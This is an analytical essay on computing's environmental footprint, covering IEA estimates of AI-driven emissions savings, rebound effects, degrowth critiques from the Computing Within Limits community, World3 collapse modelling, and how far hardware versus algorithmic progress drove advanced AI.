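The IEA estimates that if industry, transport and buildings widely adopted existing AI applications, emissions in 2035 would be 1,400 million tonnes lower. That is about four times what the agency expects data centres to emit that year, and three times what they would emit if AI grew much faster. The estimate excludes any breakthroughs that AI might bring. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) gives the saving as about 5% of energy-related emissions. The IEA concluded that fears of AI accelerating climate change were overstated,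 but also that the savings were far smaller than the world needs.

The estimate assumes widespread adoption rather than predicting it. The IEA acknowledges that "there is currently no momentum" to ensure it and that the effect in 2035 could be marginal. Only 2% of the money that energy start-ups have raised went to companies focused on AI, according to RiEnergia. In the agency's 2026 survey of energy companies, a lack of digital skills was the biggest obstacle to using more AI. Data centres are growing much faster than the use of AI to save energy.

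*Climate Change*, written by computer scientists who met at Dagstuhl in 2025, raises further objections. Claimed savings nearly always lie in the future, and hardly anyone checks afterwards whether they happened, a problem the paper calls "chronic potentialitis". Researchers may also overstate a saving by choosing the wrong baseline. Suppose AI control cuts a building's energy use by 10%, but an engineer adjusting the old thermostats would have cut it by 6%. AI then deserves credit for only four percentage points. It is also unclear how long the credit should last, because once every car has route-planning software, a driver without it is no longer a realistic comparison.

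Most published studies are optimistic, but few look at the economy as a whole. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* covers 523 environmental studies, of which 82% predict that AI's effects will be positive. The figure is 92% among studies of particular applications, such as smart grids, which is unsurprising because researchers often study applications designed to help the environment. Only 11% of the studies consider wider changes in behaviour and institutions, and 53% of those predict positive effects.

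### How computing adds to emissions elsewhere

Computing also makes polluting activities cheaper. BP's experience with supercomputers showed that better computing can help oil companies find oil. Luccioni and colleagues describe a deal in which Microsoft supplied AI to help ExxonMobil produce another 50,000 barrels a day in Texas and New Mexico. Burning a barrel of crude releases about 0.43 tonnes of CO2, so the extra oil would release nearly 8 million tonnes a year, more than 4% of the emissions the IEA attributes to generating electricity for all the world's data centres.

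The true increase would be smaller than that, because extra oil lowers the price a little and some competitors then produce less. But Microsoft's carbon accounts left out the deal, according to Luccioni and colleagues, and that treats the effect as zero. Anyone who credits computing with the fuel that route planning saves should also count against it the fuel that better drilling brings to market.

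Targeted advertising persuades people to buy things they otherwise wouldn't. Amazon's recommendation system generates almost a third of the company's sales, but many of those customers would have bought something similar anyway, and nobody outside the company can tell how many. Self-driving cars could use less fuel per trip but still raise emissions if they draw passengers away from trains and buses.

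The largest effect may come from economic growth. The IEA estimates that if AI boosts growth, world energy demand in 2035 could be 1 to 4% higher than it would be otherwise. It also estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules a year by then, about 3% of the energy that final users consume, so either effect could be larger. The agency thinks energy policy and energy technology will matter much more than AI-driven growth, partly because the growth would be concentrated in services and rich countries, where output takes less energy.

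### The rebound effect and Jevons' paradox

When efficiency makes something cheaper, people usually consume more of it, and this rebound effect cancels part or all of the saving. Suppose new chips use half as much electricity per calculation. Electricity use would fall by half if people ran as many calculations as before, but they run more because calculations are now cheaper. Economists call this a direct rebound. Customers who don't want more calculations spend the money they save on other things that use energy, such as flights, which is an indirect rebound. Cheap calculations also make possible new products and industries that need energy.

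The rebound rate is the share of the expected saving that this extra consumption cancels. At 60%, for example, people keep 40% of the saving. Above 100%, they use more than before the improvement. This is called Jevons' paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 1860s that Britain burned more coal as steam engines and furnaces became more efficient.

The size of the direct rebound depends on how strongly people respond to prices. Let $\varepsilon$ be the number of calculations per kilowatt-hour, and let $\eta$ be the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If electricity were the only cost, energy use $E$ would follow

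$$E \propto \varepsilon^{\,\eta - 1}$$

With $\eta = 0.5$, doubling efficiency multiplies energy use by $2^{-0.5}$, or 0.71. This saves 29% of the energy instead of the 50% that would be saved if demand stayed the same, a rebound of about 41%. With $\eta = 1.5$, energy use rises by 41%. Such an increase is called Jevons' paradox, and it happens whenever $\eta$ is above 1. But chips are a large part of the cost of AI, so saving electricity alone lowers the price by less and causes a smaller rebound.

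This is why the rebound can differ so much between uses. Once their homes are warm enough, few people turn up the heating just because a smart thermostat has lowered the bill, so much of the saving should last. Demand for AI is nowhere near such a limit. If the energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity, people must have run the equivalent of fifteen times as many tasks.

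This looks like Jevons' paradox but doesn't prove it. The paradox requires that efficiency gains caused the growth, but AI also became much better at its tasks, which would have attracted users even at the old price. Forecasts of rapid growth have also been wrong before. During the dot-com boom around 2000, some analysts predicted that computing's energy use would explode, but it didn't, because efficiency improved faster than they expected. Luccioni and colleagues accept this history but see no reason why AI must repeat it.

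### When savings turn into extra emissions

Rebound can change whether computing raises or lowers emissions. Let $F$ be the direct footprint, $S$ the savings that computing makes possible before any rebound, and $r$ the rebound rate. The net addition to emissions is

$$N = F - (1 - r)\,S$$

In an invented example, a sector emits $F$ = 1.5 billion tonnes and makes savings of $S$ = 3 billion tonnes possible. Without rebound, it lowers world emissions by 1.5 billion tonnes. If rebound cancels 60% of the savings, 1.2 billion tonnes remain, and the sector adds 0.3 billion tonnes. The sector raises emissions when the share of savings lost to rebound exceeds $r = 1 - F/S$, which is 50% here. If the sector also helps others to extract fossil fuels that add another 0.3 billion tonnes, the threshold falls to 40%.

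The same formula shows how much the IEA's estimate for 2035 depends on adoption. If data centres emit 350 million tonnes and all 1,400 million tonnes of estimated savings are achieved, AI would lower emissions at any rebound below 75%. The table gives the net change in millions of tonnes when only part of these savings is achieved, using illustrative shares and rebound rates.

| Share of savings carried out | No rebound | 50% rebound | 100% rebound |
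|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1,050 | −350 | +350 |
| 50% | −350 | 0 | +350 |
| 25% | 0 | +175 | +350 |

If people make only a quarter of the savings, AI at best cuts emissions by as much as it adds. The table is slightly unfair to AI because it attributes all data-centre emissions to AI, including those from ordinary email and video, but it leaves out chip factories, oil extraction and economic growth.

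### The Dagstuhl manifesto and the case for AI in the energy transition

The Dagstuhl participants reject what they call "digital exceptionalism", the argument that computing can be allowed to keep growing because its indirect benefits outweigh its direct harm. They think this argument is probably wrong, because it relies on selected examples and ignores harmful indirect effects. They believe computing mainly makes it cheaper and easier to do more of everything, including things that cause emissions, and is probably bringing the world past 2°C of warming sooner.

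They commit to absolute reductions in computing's emissions. They want hardware to last longer and be easier to repair, software to need less energy, and people to sometimes solve a problem without a computer. They also want computing conferences and industry events to cut their emissions by about 7% a year. Clean electricity alone would not satisfy them, because solar panels and wind turbines are in limited supply, and a wind farm that powers a new data centre can't also replace a coal plant.

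Their evidence is stronger for computing's direct footprint than for its net effect. They argue that efficiency increases demand by more than it saves, because world emissions kept rising for decades while computing made the economy more efficient. But population and incomes were also growing, and emissions might have risen faster without computers. Their claim that "all available evidence" shows computing worsening other sectors' impacts is too strong, since about half of the studies of AI's wider effects reach a positive conclusion.

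Supporters of AI reply that it could speed up the energy transition. Besides the savings in the IEA's estimate, it might help researchers find materials for better batteries or carbon capture, and one such discovery could matter more than many small gains in efficiency. Technology companies are also the largest corporate buyers of long-term renewable power contracts, and IEA (2025) notes that they have signed deals for existing nuclear plants, small new reactors and batteries. A guaranteed buyer helps a developer borrow money for a wind farm, and the whole grid may later benefit from cheaper technology.

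The same companies are also investing in gas. In the United States, developers who face long waits for a grid connection are planning their own gas plants. The IEA thinks data centres could have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation by 2030, mostly in the United States. Gas plants can run for decades, so these may raise emissions long after the shortage of grid connections ends. Claims about new materials remain mostly hypothetical, as Luccioni and colleagues stress, though a discovery could still happen even if no one can predict it.

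The two sides disagree less about what would help. The Dagstuhl participants accept that the world will need more computing to understand and adapt to a changing climate, and that efficiency could reduce emissions if society limited demand. A binding limit on emissions would do this. If governments issued a fixed number of emission permits and enforced the limit, a rebound in electricity use would raise the price of permits but not the emissions they cover. Without such a limit, cheaper energy services can keep adding to demand.

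### How large the net effect could be

The IEA's figures give a rough range for AI's effect on emissions in 2035. If people make all the savings, with no rebound and no extra economic growth, AI and the data centres behind it would lower emissions by about 1,050 million tonnes, or 3% of current global emissions from burning fuel. At the other extreme, nobody makes the savings, fast-growing data centres emit 500 million tonnes, and extra economic growth raises energy demand by 4%. If emissions rose in proportion to demand, that growth would add another 1,400 million tonnes, bringing the total increase to 1,900 million, or about 5%. Both extremes are unlikely, and the second probably overstates the effect of growth, because energy should be cleaner by 2035 and the growth would be mostly in services.

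The part of this range above zero seems more likely as things stand, because data centres are already causing emissions, while most of the savings depend on investments and rules that don't exist yet. For computing as a whole, a net increase is also more likely than a decrease. Its direct footprint is 2 to 4% of world emissions, and if it supplied close to a third of past productivity growth, it also made a lot of extra consumption possible. That consumption includes higher living standards, so an assessment that counts the emissions as a harm of computing must also count those gains as a benefit. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much better engineering and replaced travel have offset the increase in emissions.

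The evidence on water and minerals is thinner. Fewer than 5% of the environmental studies in the review deal with water, and studies of water, materials, land or biodiversity tend to be more negative than those on energy. Computing can help to find leaking pipes or recover metals from waste, but most of the measured effects come from the resources it consumes. It probably makes some local shortages worse, and its demand for memory chips has already worsened shortages in electronics.

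Any net increase in emissions would cause harm, though comparing that harm with a risk of extinction requires a separate argument. The amount of harm depends heavily on decisions outside computing. The same data centre causes far less harm on a clean grid than on a coal-fired one, and fuel savings last longer where taxes or limits stop people from spending them on more fuel.

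## What if ecological limits end economic growth?

Estimates of computing's future emissions usually assume that the world economy will keep growing. *Computing Within Limits*, by researchers who have held a yearly workshop since 2015, questions whether it can. If growth cannot continue, people will need computers that are useful in a poorer world, and may no longer be able to build the most advanced ones.

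### A field that grew up with growth

For most of computing's history, transistors per chip, disk storage and network speeds all grew exponentially. *Computing Within Limits* argues that researchers came to expect this growth to continue. Meanwhile, ecologists and climate scientists were finding that humanity had already passed several planetary limits. People emit too much greenhouse gas, catch too many fish, and use up soil and groundwater faster than nature replaces them.

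The Limits researchers describe a cycle they call the "cornucopian paradigm". When a company designs a popular new service, such as video on phones, network operators and data-centre owners add capacity to meet demand. The extra capacity then lets designers offer services that need even more, such as sharper video. Unlike the rebound effect, this cycle doesn't need an efficiency gain to start. The cycle could slow for video, because people have only so many hours a day to watch, but AI agents can work on long tasks unattended.

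### What the Limits researchers take from Daly and Tainter

The economist Herman Daly distinguished growth, an increase in quantity, from development, an improvement in quality. In his steady-state economy, the flow of materials and energy would stay roughly constant, at a level ecosystems can sustain, while knowledge and culture kept developing. Computing could keep improving too, as long as the economy as a whole used no more material. Daly also thought rich countries should use fewer resources to leave poor countries room to grow.

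Raghavan and Pargman (2017), in *Means and Ends in Human-Computer Interaction*, adopt Daly's view that growth has become "uneconomic", meaning that a little more production now does more harm than good once environmental damage is included. They would accept a fall in GDP if well-being held steady or rose. Their claim is about further growth, so it is compatible with growth having brought enormous gains over the past two centuries. It is hard to prove because it requires putting a price on environmental damage, and the answer could differ between poor and rich countries.

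They draw on the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's account of how societies such as the Romans and the Maya collapsed. In his account, societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, specialists and infrastructure. The early solutions take few resources and bring large benefits, but later ones take more and achieve less. All of them need upkeep, and eventually a society lacks the resources to maintain them and declines over decades or centuries.

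Computing adds layers that need upkeep, but it also makes administration much cheaper, on a scale no ancient society managed. Tainter's cases are therefore an uncertain guide to the modern world. The Limits researchers don't think collapse is inevitable. They hope modern science and knowledge of past collapses will allow a planned transition to something like Daly's economy.

### Benign computing

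Barath Raghavan, one of the group, turned these concerns into rules for designers in a 2015 paper that introduced the term "benign computing". According to *A pluriverse of local worlds* (de Valk, 2021), Raghavan wanted designers to avoid the trap of Sevareid's Law, which holds that solutions are the chief source of problems.

Raghavan and Pargman give an example from farming. Cattle on pasture eat the grass and fertilise it with their manure. Feedlots produce more meat, but farmers then have to grow corn elsewhere, buy synthetic fertiliser for it, and get rid of the manure. Cloud services follow a similar pattern. They let people reach their files from any device, but they also put a company between users and their data, and that company can watch or censor the users.

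Raghavan's rules are meant to make such side effects smaller and easier to correct:

- **Scale out.** Many small systems with different owners should work together, instead of one owner running an ever larger system.
- **Fail well.** When one part breaks, the others should keep working, much as a varied ecosystem can survive the loss of a species.
- **Keep the design open.** Other people should be able to adapt the hardware and software to their own needs.
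- **Do this at every level.** The parts of a system should follow the same rules as the whole.

Designers should also keep checking whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and ask a wide range of people what counts as a benefit or a drawback. *Taming Limits with Approximate Networking* (2016) applies the rules to internet access and argues that an imperfect connection can be very useful where good infrastructure is missing.

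Benign computing is a solution, so Sevareid's Law should apply to it too. Thousands of small servers can use more energy than one efficient data centre doing the same work. The social network Mastodon comes close to Raghavan's model because independent communities run their own connected servers, but de Valk says its software is "not particularly sustainable".

A study of Haiti after the 2010 earthquake gives an example of failing well. Political and financial obstacles held up official repairs, so many survivors rebuilt services themselves. They installed large private water tanks, and some wealthier households let poorer neighbours draw electricity through extension cords. The Limits researchers treat such cases as possible models of a future with fewer resources and no outside help. But Haitians could still get tanks and cables from a working industrial economy, which might not be possible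 in a worldwide decline.

None of this means giving up computers. Raghavan and Pargman reject a "neo-luddite perspective", and *Computing Within Limits* accepts spending resources now to prepare for scarcity later. It also recommends virtual meetings instead of flights.

### Ten years of workshop papers

*Overview over the first decade of LIMITS*, a May 2026 review by three Norwegian researchers who had never published at the workshop, covers 160 of its 162 papers. The researchers searched the texts for words linked to the group's principles, and one of them classified each paper by hand. About a third of the papers mainly argued a position, a third reported observations and a third proposed solutions. Few produced working hardware or software. The exceptions include solar-powered web servers and new uses for old phones.

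*Computing Within Limits* made questioning growth its first principle in 2018, but terms such as "degrowth" appeared in none of the 2019 papers and 7% of those from 2020. The share rose to 50% in 2024 and 57% in 2025. Over the whole period, around 60% of papers mentioned efficiency, but only around 20% also mentioned the rebound effect, which is surprising because the community regards efficiency alone as inadequate.

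Word counts are a crude measure, because a paper that mentions scarcity once counts as much as one devoted to it. The review found words for long time frames in 63% of papers. *The LIMITS of Time* (Biira and Doğan, 2026) screened 159 of the workshop's papers for any real engagement with time and found it in only 51 (32%), even after loosening the criteria to include implicit assumptions. The two reviews measured different things, but the contrast suggests that many papers mention the long term without analysing it.

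### Adding data centres to a model of collapse

The workshop takes its name partly from *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, a think tank. Its computer model, World3, simulates population, industry, farming, natural resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. In the standard run, industry grows until resources become scarce and expensive to extract. Too little capital is then left to maintain factories, and output collapses. Doubling the resources lets growth continue until pollution causes the collapse instead. Very rapid technological progress leads to a milder decline, and the simulated world becomes stable and prosperous only in a run that also includes changes in social values.

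*Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model for Examining the Impact* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025) added data centres to the standard run. It assigned a share of industrial output to AI, converted that share into pollution from carbon and electronic waste, and let pollution per unit of that output fall over time as technology improved. It changed nothing else. The table compares the results with the standard run. The ecological footprint is humanity's use of resources relative to what the Earth can regenerate.

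| Year | Long-lived pollution | Ecological footprint |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +1% | 0% |
| 2040 | +4% | +8% |
| 2060 | +22% | +7% |
| 2080 | +37% | +4% |
| 2100 | +45% | +11% |

Pollution peaked later than in the standard run, but only 4% higher. The 45% figure for 2100 looks more dramatic because it is a percentage of the pollution that remains long after the peak.

The model was bound to produce more pollution, because the researchers added a source of pollution and none of AI's possible benefits. They call the study a proof of concept and warn that each of their AI figures could be wrong by a factor of ten. The study shows that World3 can include data centres, but it can't establish whether computing makes collapse more likely, and it doesn't report the effect on population or living standards.

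World3 has been controversial from the start. On the day of its launch, the economists Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker wrote in the Washington Post that its results were "very sensitive to particular assumptions", as Resources' *Limits to the Growth Debate* recounts. In 1973, H. S. D. Cole argued that small changes to a few figures could change the model's result from collapse to growth.

In a passage that Keen (2020) quotes, the economist William Nordhaus attacked a forerunner of the model for predicting, without reference to economic theory or data, that living standards would peak in 1990. In *Lethal Model 2* (1992), Nordhaus placed the report in a tradition of pessimism going back to Malthus. According to Guliyeva and colleagues, he argued that the later World3 still lacked empirical support and gave too little weight to innovation and how economies adjust.

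Defenders reply that World3 explores patterns of behaviour and was never meant to forecast dates. They also point out that later data have followed several of its runs quite closely. But a 2021 comparison found that the data best matched two runs with different futures. The run with doubled resources ends in collapse and the one with rapid technological progress avoids it, so we can't tell from the fit so far which is coming.

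*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the World3 model to newer data and still got a collapse in the coming decade, with most peaks higher and a few years later than in the original. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* notes that the recalibrated curves implied a significant slump by 2025, and that vehicle production has not followed the predicted fall in industrial output. One missed date doesn't refute a model of long-run patterns, but defenders who excuse World3's misses because it is not a forecast can't count its matches as strong evidence that it is right.

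### Can the economy grow without using more resources?

Most economists expect people to respond to scarcity by using less of a resource or finding a substitute. When copper becomes expensive, for instance, builders of power lines can use aluminium, and recyclers have more reason to recover old cables. Economists use the term "decoupling" for an economy growing faster than its use of resources. Decoupling is absolute if resource use stays flat or falls.

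Raghavan and Pargman argued in 2017 that no economy had sustained absolute decoupling in the past century, except in narrow cases such as a single product or sector. The evidence for decoupling carbon emissions from growth has become stronger, since world CO2 emissions may have peaked in 2025 while the economy was still growing. Guliyeva and colleagues describe a 2015 recalibration of the World3 model that also found signs of decoupling. Services had grown faster than the model predicted, helped by information technology, and food production had increased with less damage to land.

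Carbon is a relatively easy case, however, because wind, sunlight and nuclear power can replace fossil fuels. Doing the same for all materials would be much harder. If the economy grew by 3% a year for a century, it would be about 19 times as large. To keep total resource use flat, people would have to produce each unit of output with about a nineteenth of today's resources. That is easy to imagine for software but very hard to imagine for housing or food.

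Part of the disagreement is about what "growth" means. If software improves without using more material, economists try to count the improvement as growth, while Daly would call it development. Someone who expects most future growth to come from such improvements could accept his limit on materials and still expect GDP to rise.

Optimists also argue that computing helps societies survive shocks. Weather forecasts already save lives, and they would be worth more in a hotter climate. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many offices and schools kept going by video call. Resilience, a website about sustainability, draws on Tainter's work to reply that technology adds to the complexity a society has to maintain with a constant supply of energy and resources.

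Which effect is larger depends on the system. A weather service can protect one supercomputer with backup power and send warnings to millions of people by radio. A shop that can take only electronic payments has to close when the network fails, even if its shelves are full.

### Would ecological decline prevent general AI?

The most advanced AI depends on unusually long supply chains. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan with machines from ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. ASML relies on specialised suppliers in many countries. A leading chip factory costs more than $10 billion. *Peak Complexity* argues that the features that make modern supply chains work also make them vulnerable and hard to repair, because the people in them can't see the whole system.

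A severe worldwide decline could therefore stop progress in AI hardware long before it stopped people from using simpler computers. Existing AI chips last only about five years, so they could not make up for a lack of new ones for long. Research papers and trained models would survive as files, and researchers might still find ways to do more with older machines, but researchers could no longer count on having more compute each year. Guliyeva and colleagues suggest simulating an "AI stagnation" scenario, in which regulation or shortages of raw materials hold AI back, but they have not yet run it.

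A milder decline might hardly slow AI. There would be less money to invest, but governments and companies could put a larger share of it into AI, especially if they saw AI as a way out of stagnation or as a military necessity. Ecological decline could then deprive people of computing's everyday benefits first, while AI, its most dangerous branch, kept running. The current shortage of memory chips, which mainly affects buyers of cheap phones, shows how this could happen.

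The order of events matters too. Let $d$ be the chance that a severe decline comes before general AI, $a$ the chance of ever building general AI if it doesn't, and $b$ the chance if it does. The overall chance is then

$$P = (1-d)\,a + d\,b$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that $a$ is 80% and $b$ is 10%. If decline has a 10% chance of coming first, the chance of general AI is 73%, so ecological limits barely change the outlook. If decline has a 70% chance of coming first, the chance of general AI is 31%. People who expect an early collapse therefore have less reason to fear advanced AI, and people who expect general AI within a few years have less reason to think that resource limits will prevent it. The more likely one of these harms is, the less likely the other becomes, but both can still count against computing because they could occur in different futures.

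Delay could also become permanent. Lent argues in *Reweaving Society's Fabric* that survivors of a worldwide collapse might never rebuild an advanced society, because earlier generations had used up the easily accessible fuels and ores. This would rule out dangerous AI, but it could itself be an existential catastrophe. Lent may underestimate what survivors could salvage. Ruined cities would contain large amounts of refined steel, copper and aluminium, though people would still need energy to melt and reshape them.

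## How much does general progress in computing contribute to advanced AI?

Resource limits could hold AI back only because AI depends on so much else in computing. Most of that came from people who weren't trying to build AI, such as makers of video games and owners of websites. If their work made advanced AI possible, some of AI's good and bad effects may count as effects of computing in general.

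### From video games to image recognition

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a program now known as AlexNet in a yearly contest for recognising objects in photographs. AlexNet was a neural network, a program that contains millions of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers little by little until the program gives the right answers. Each entrant could make five guesses per photo. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for about 15% of the photos, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Within a few years nearly everyone in the field had switched to neural networks.

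AlexNet's basic design and training method dated from the 1980s. Researchers then lacked fast enough machines and enough training examples, both of which other parts of computing later supplied. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two graphics cards that Nvidia sold to video-game players for about $500 each. Drawing a game scene and training a neural network both involve doing the same simple arithmetic on a huge number of values at once. In 2007, Nvidia had released software that let programmers use its cards for calculations other than graphics. Training took less than a week, but would probably have taken months on ordinary processors. The 1.2 million training photos came from the web, and researchers had hired workers through an Amazon website to label them.

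Chatbots also depend on general progress in computing. Developers trained them on web pages, forum posts and shared program code that people had written for one another. Cloud companies already knew how to run warehouses of servers for business customers, and programmers had given away much of the software that AI developers build on. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. All five had grown rich from other businesses, such as online shopping, advertising and databases.

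Removing any one contribution from general computing would probably have delayed AI without preventing it. Without gamers' demand for graphics chips, for instance, someone would have had to pay to develop similar chips for AI when the field had few results to show.

### How researchers separate compute from algorithms

Researchers measure training compute in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's chatbot Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, a billion times as many. Over the same years, researchers also found better algorithms, so a given amount of compute now achieves more.

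To compare the two, researchers ask how much compute an old method would need to match a new one. If the old method needs ten times as much, the new one is worth a tenfold increase in compute. Let $T$ be the training compute and $A$ the efficiency of today's methods relative to some starting year. "Effective compute" is then

$$E = A \times T$$

For AlexNet's level of accuracy, $A$ reached 44 by 2019, according to a study cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study from Epoch AI, gives the usual figure of about threefold a year. That amounts to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, while training compute grew about ten-million-fold. Because the two gains multiply, the fair comparison is between their logarithms, about 4.3 and 7. By that measure, extra compute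 supplied roughly three-fifths of the growth in effective compute, and better methods supplied the rest.

Newer estimates of the second part are higher and very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times. This estimate also covers post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

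MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress at 16- to 60-fold a year for catching up with a level that some model has already reached. Catching up is easier because developers can train a small model on a large one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. But somebody had to train the larger model first, so rates of catching up are weak evidence of how fast algorithms could advance the frontier on their own.

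### Better chips or more money?

Compute has grown because chips improved and because companies bought far more of them. The table gives recent growth rates.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× (4× to 6×) | since 2020 |
| Performance of AI supercomputers | 2.5× | 2019–2025 |
| Cost of their hardware | 2× | 2019–2025 |
| Their power needs | 2× | 2019–2025 |
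| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |

The supercomputer figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which uses data on 500 systems. Performance doubled every nine months, or one and a third times a year, while cost doubled once a year. Performance per dollar therefore rose by a third of a doubling each year, or about 26%. By this measure, about a quarter of the growth in performance came from better hardware and three-quarters from higher spending.

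This understates the role of chip progress, because cheap chips made the spending worthwhile. The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips and cost $7 billion. Chips that double in performance every two years, the pace of Moore's law, improve 32-fold in a decade. With chips ten years behind, the same computing power would have cost over $220 billion, and it is hard to imagine anyone paying that for an unproven technology.

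By January 2026, the world's stock of AI chips had passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Growth has slowed since the rush after ChatGPT. Quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and are now growing 2.5-fold a year, Epoch AI reports. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

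### How far could AI have come on slower hardware?

If effective compute is simply $A \times T$, better algorithms can replace faster chips. If chips had stopped improving in 2013, developers in 2023 would have had about 1/32 of the compute for the same money. Algorithms improving threefold a year would make up that loss in a little over three years, and algorithms improving tenfold a year would do so in about eighteen months.

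The 44-fold saving in the AlexNet figures equals about eleven years of Moore's law, so the methods of 2019 could in principle have matched AlexNet on hardware from about 2001. But the web of 2001 had far fewer photographs to learn from, and researchers found the methods of 2019 by running many experiments on fast machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with experiments taking the rest.

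Gundlach and colleagues found a deeper problem with the formula, which is that some improvements in algorithms save more compute at larger scales. They trained small language models, removed modern improvements, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10. They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to about 10<sup>22</sup> operations, in line with the trend for notable models in 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold, of which 88% (in logarithms) came from the switch to transformers and from a better balance between model size and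 data. For someone limited to 10<sup>16</sup> operations, a decade of better algorithms might have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 20, a smaller gain than Moore's law provided.

In that case slower hardware would also have made the algorithms less useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model, in which capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Better algorithms help here only until $A$ reaches $T$, after which capability stays at $T^2$. With 1/32 of the compute, that ceiling is about a thousand times lower, and better algorithms would not raise it.

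The real world probably lies between the two formulas. Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had under 30 million adjustable numbers, and Epoch AI points out that applying the results to models of 2023 means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues also suspect that researchers found algorithms suited to large machines because they had large machines. With little compute, they would have had more reason to look for algorithms that do well on small ones. However, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review that found the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

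In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that many algorithms work better at scale but thinks this matters little for the progress that AI companies measure now. He guesses that the companies compare new methods with those of a few months earlier, and training runs don't grow much in that time. But his point is about the near future, and over the decade from AlexNet to ChatGPT, training runs grew by many orders of magnitude.

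Recent models show that progress can continue without ever larger training runs. In a statement quoted in an internet forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That is a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, although a reply to the post suggests that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more. So a world with chips a decade behind ours would probably have reached today's AI more than three years later. How much later depends on what its researchers would have discovered, which nobody can observe.

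### Databases, networks, theory and chips

Without computers there would be no AI, so all of AI's effects count toward the total effect of computing. The marginal effect differs enormously between fields.

Cunningham and colleagues use a standard result in economics that gives a rough estimate of this contribution. If a company spends efficiently, an input's share of the budget shows how strongly output responds to that input. In an invented example, chips take half of an AI company's research budget and database software takes 1%. Making chips 10% better would then raise the company's research effort by about 5%, fifty times the 0.1% gain from making databases 10% better.

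By this test, most computing research contributes little to AI at the margin. A proof that no computer can solve a certain problem efficiently hardly changes the cost of training a model. In networking, faster home broadband does little for AI now, but faster links between chips matter a great deal because 200,000 chips have to exchange results constantly. Machine-learning research contributes most directly, since a published method that saves 10% of training compute gives every developer the equivalent of 11% more hardware.

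Budget shares don't count what companies get for free, just as GDP doesn't count free services. Web text and shared software are free or nearly free, but chatbots would have been impossible without them. Budget shares also leave out the workers and profits that come from the rest of computing. Staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and many of the new employees presumably trained elsewhere in computing. A database professor may affect AI more through students who go on to work for AI companies than through papers. Oracle can afford AI chips partly because of its profits from databases.

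### Was general AI bound to follow?

Some people think general AI was always going to follow from computers. A computer can run any program that fits in its memory, so nobody could have sold machines that did payroll but couldn't train neural networks. The decisive demonstration of neural networks, in 2012, took three researchers and about $1,000 worth of gaming hardware. It is hard to see what law would have stopped them, or why anyone would have proposed one. After that, companies and governments had strong reasons to compete. The compute needed for a given level of ability also falls several-fold a year, so more groups can afford to try.

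But AlexNet could only sort photographs into a thousand categories. Getting from there to today's systems took many deliberate decisions, the largest of them about money. If three-quarters of the growth in AI supercomputers came from higher spending, companies could have slowed it by spending less, and governments could have slowed it by limiting what companies spent. Societies could have kept to narrow systems, such as those that forecast the weather or predict the shapes of proteins, and still had some of AI's best-documented benefits. Public opposition can also be effective. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local resistance helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

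Keeping to narrow systems would have been difficult, partly because general ones are convenient. By October 2026, 17% of biology preprints acknowledged the use of language models, almost as many as acknowledged specialised AI tools such as the protein program AlphaFold, according to Epoch AI. A limit on the size of training runs would also have needed constant tightening. If methods improve tenfold a year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train this year will take 10<sup>25</sup> next year. Agreements based on monitoring large computers may therefore be weaker than their designers hoped, according to the forum post about Anthropic's disclosure.

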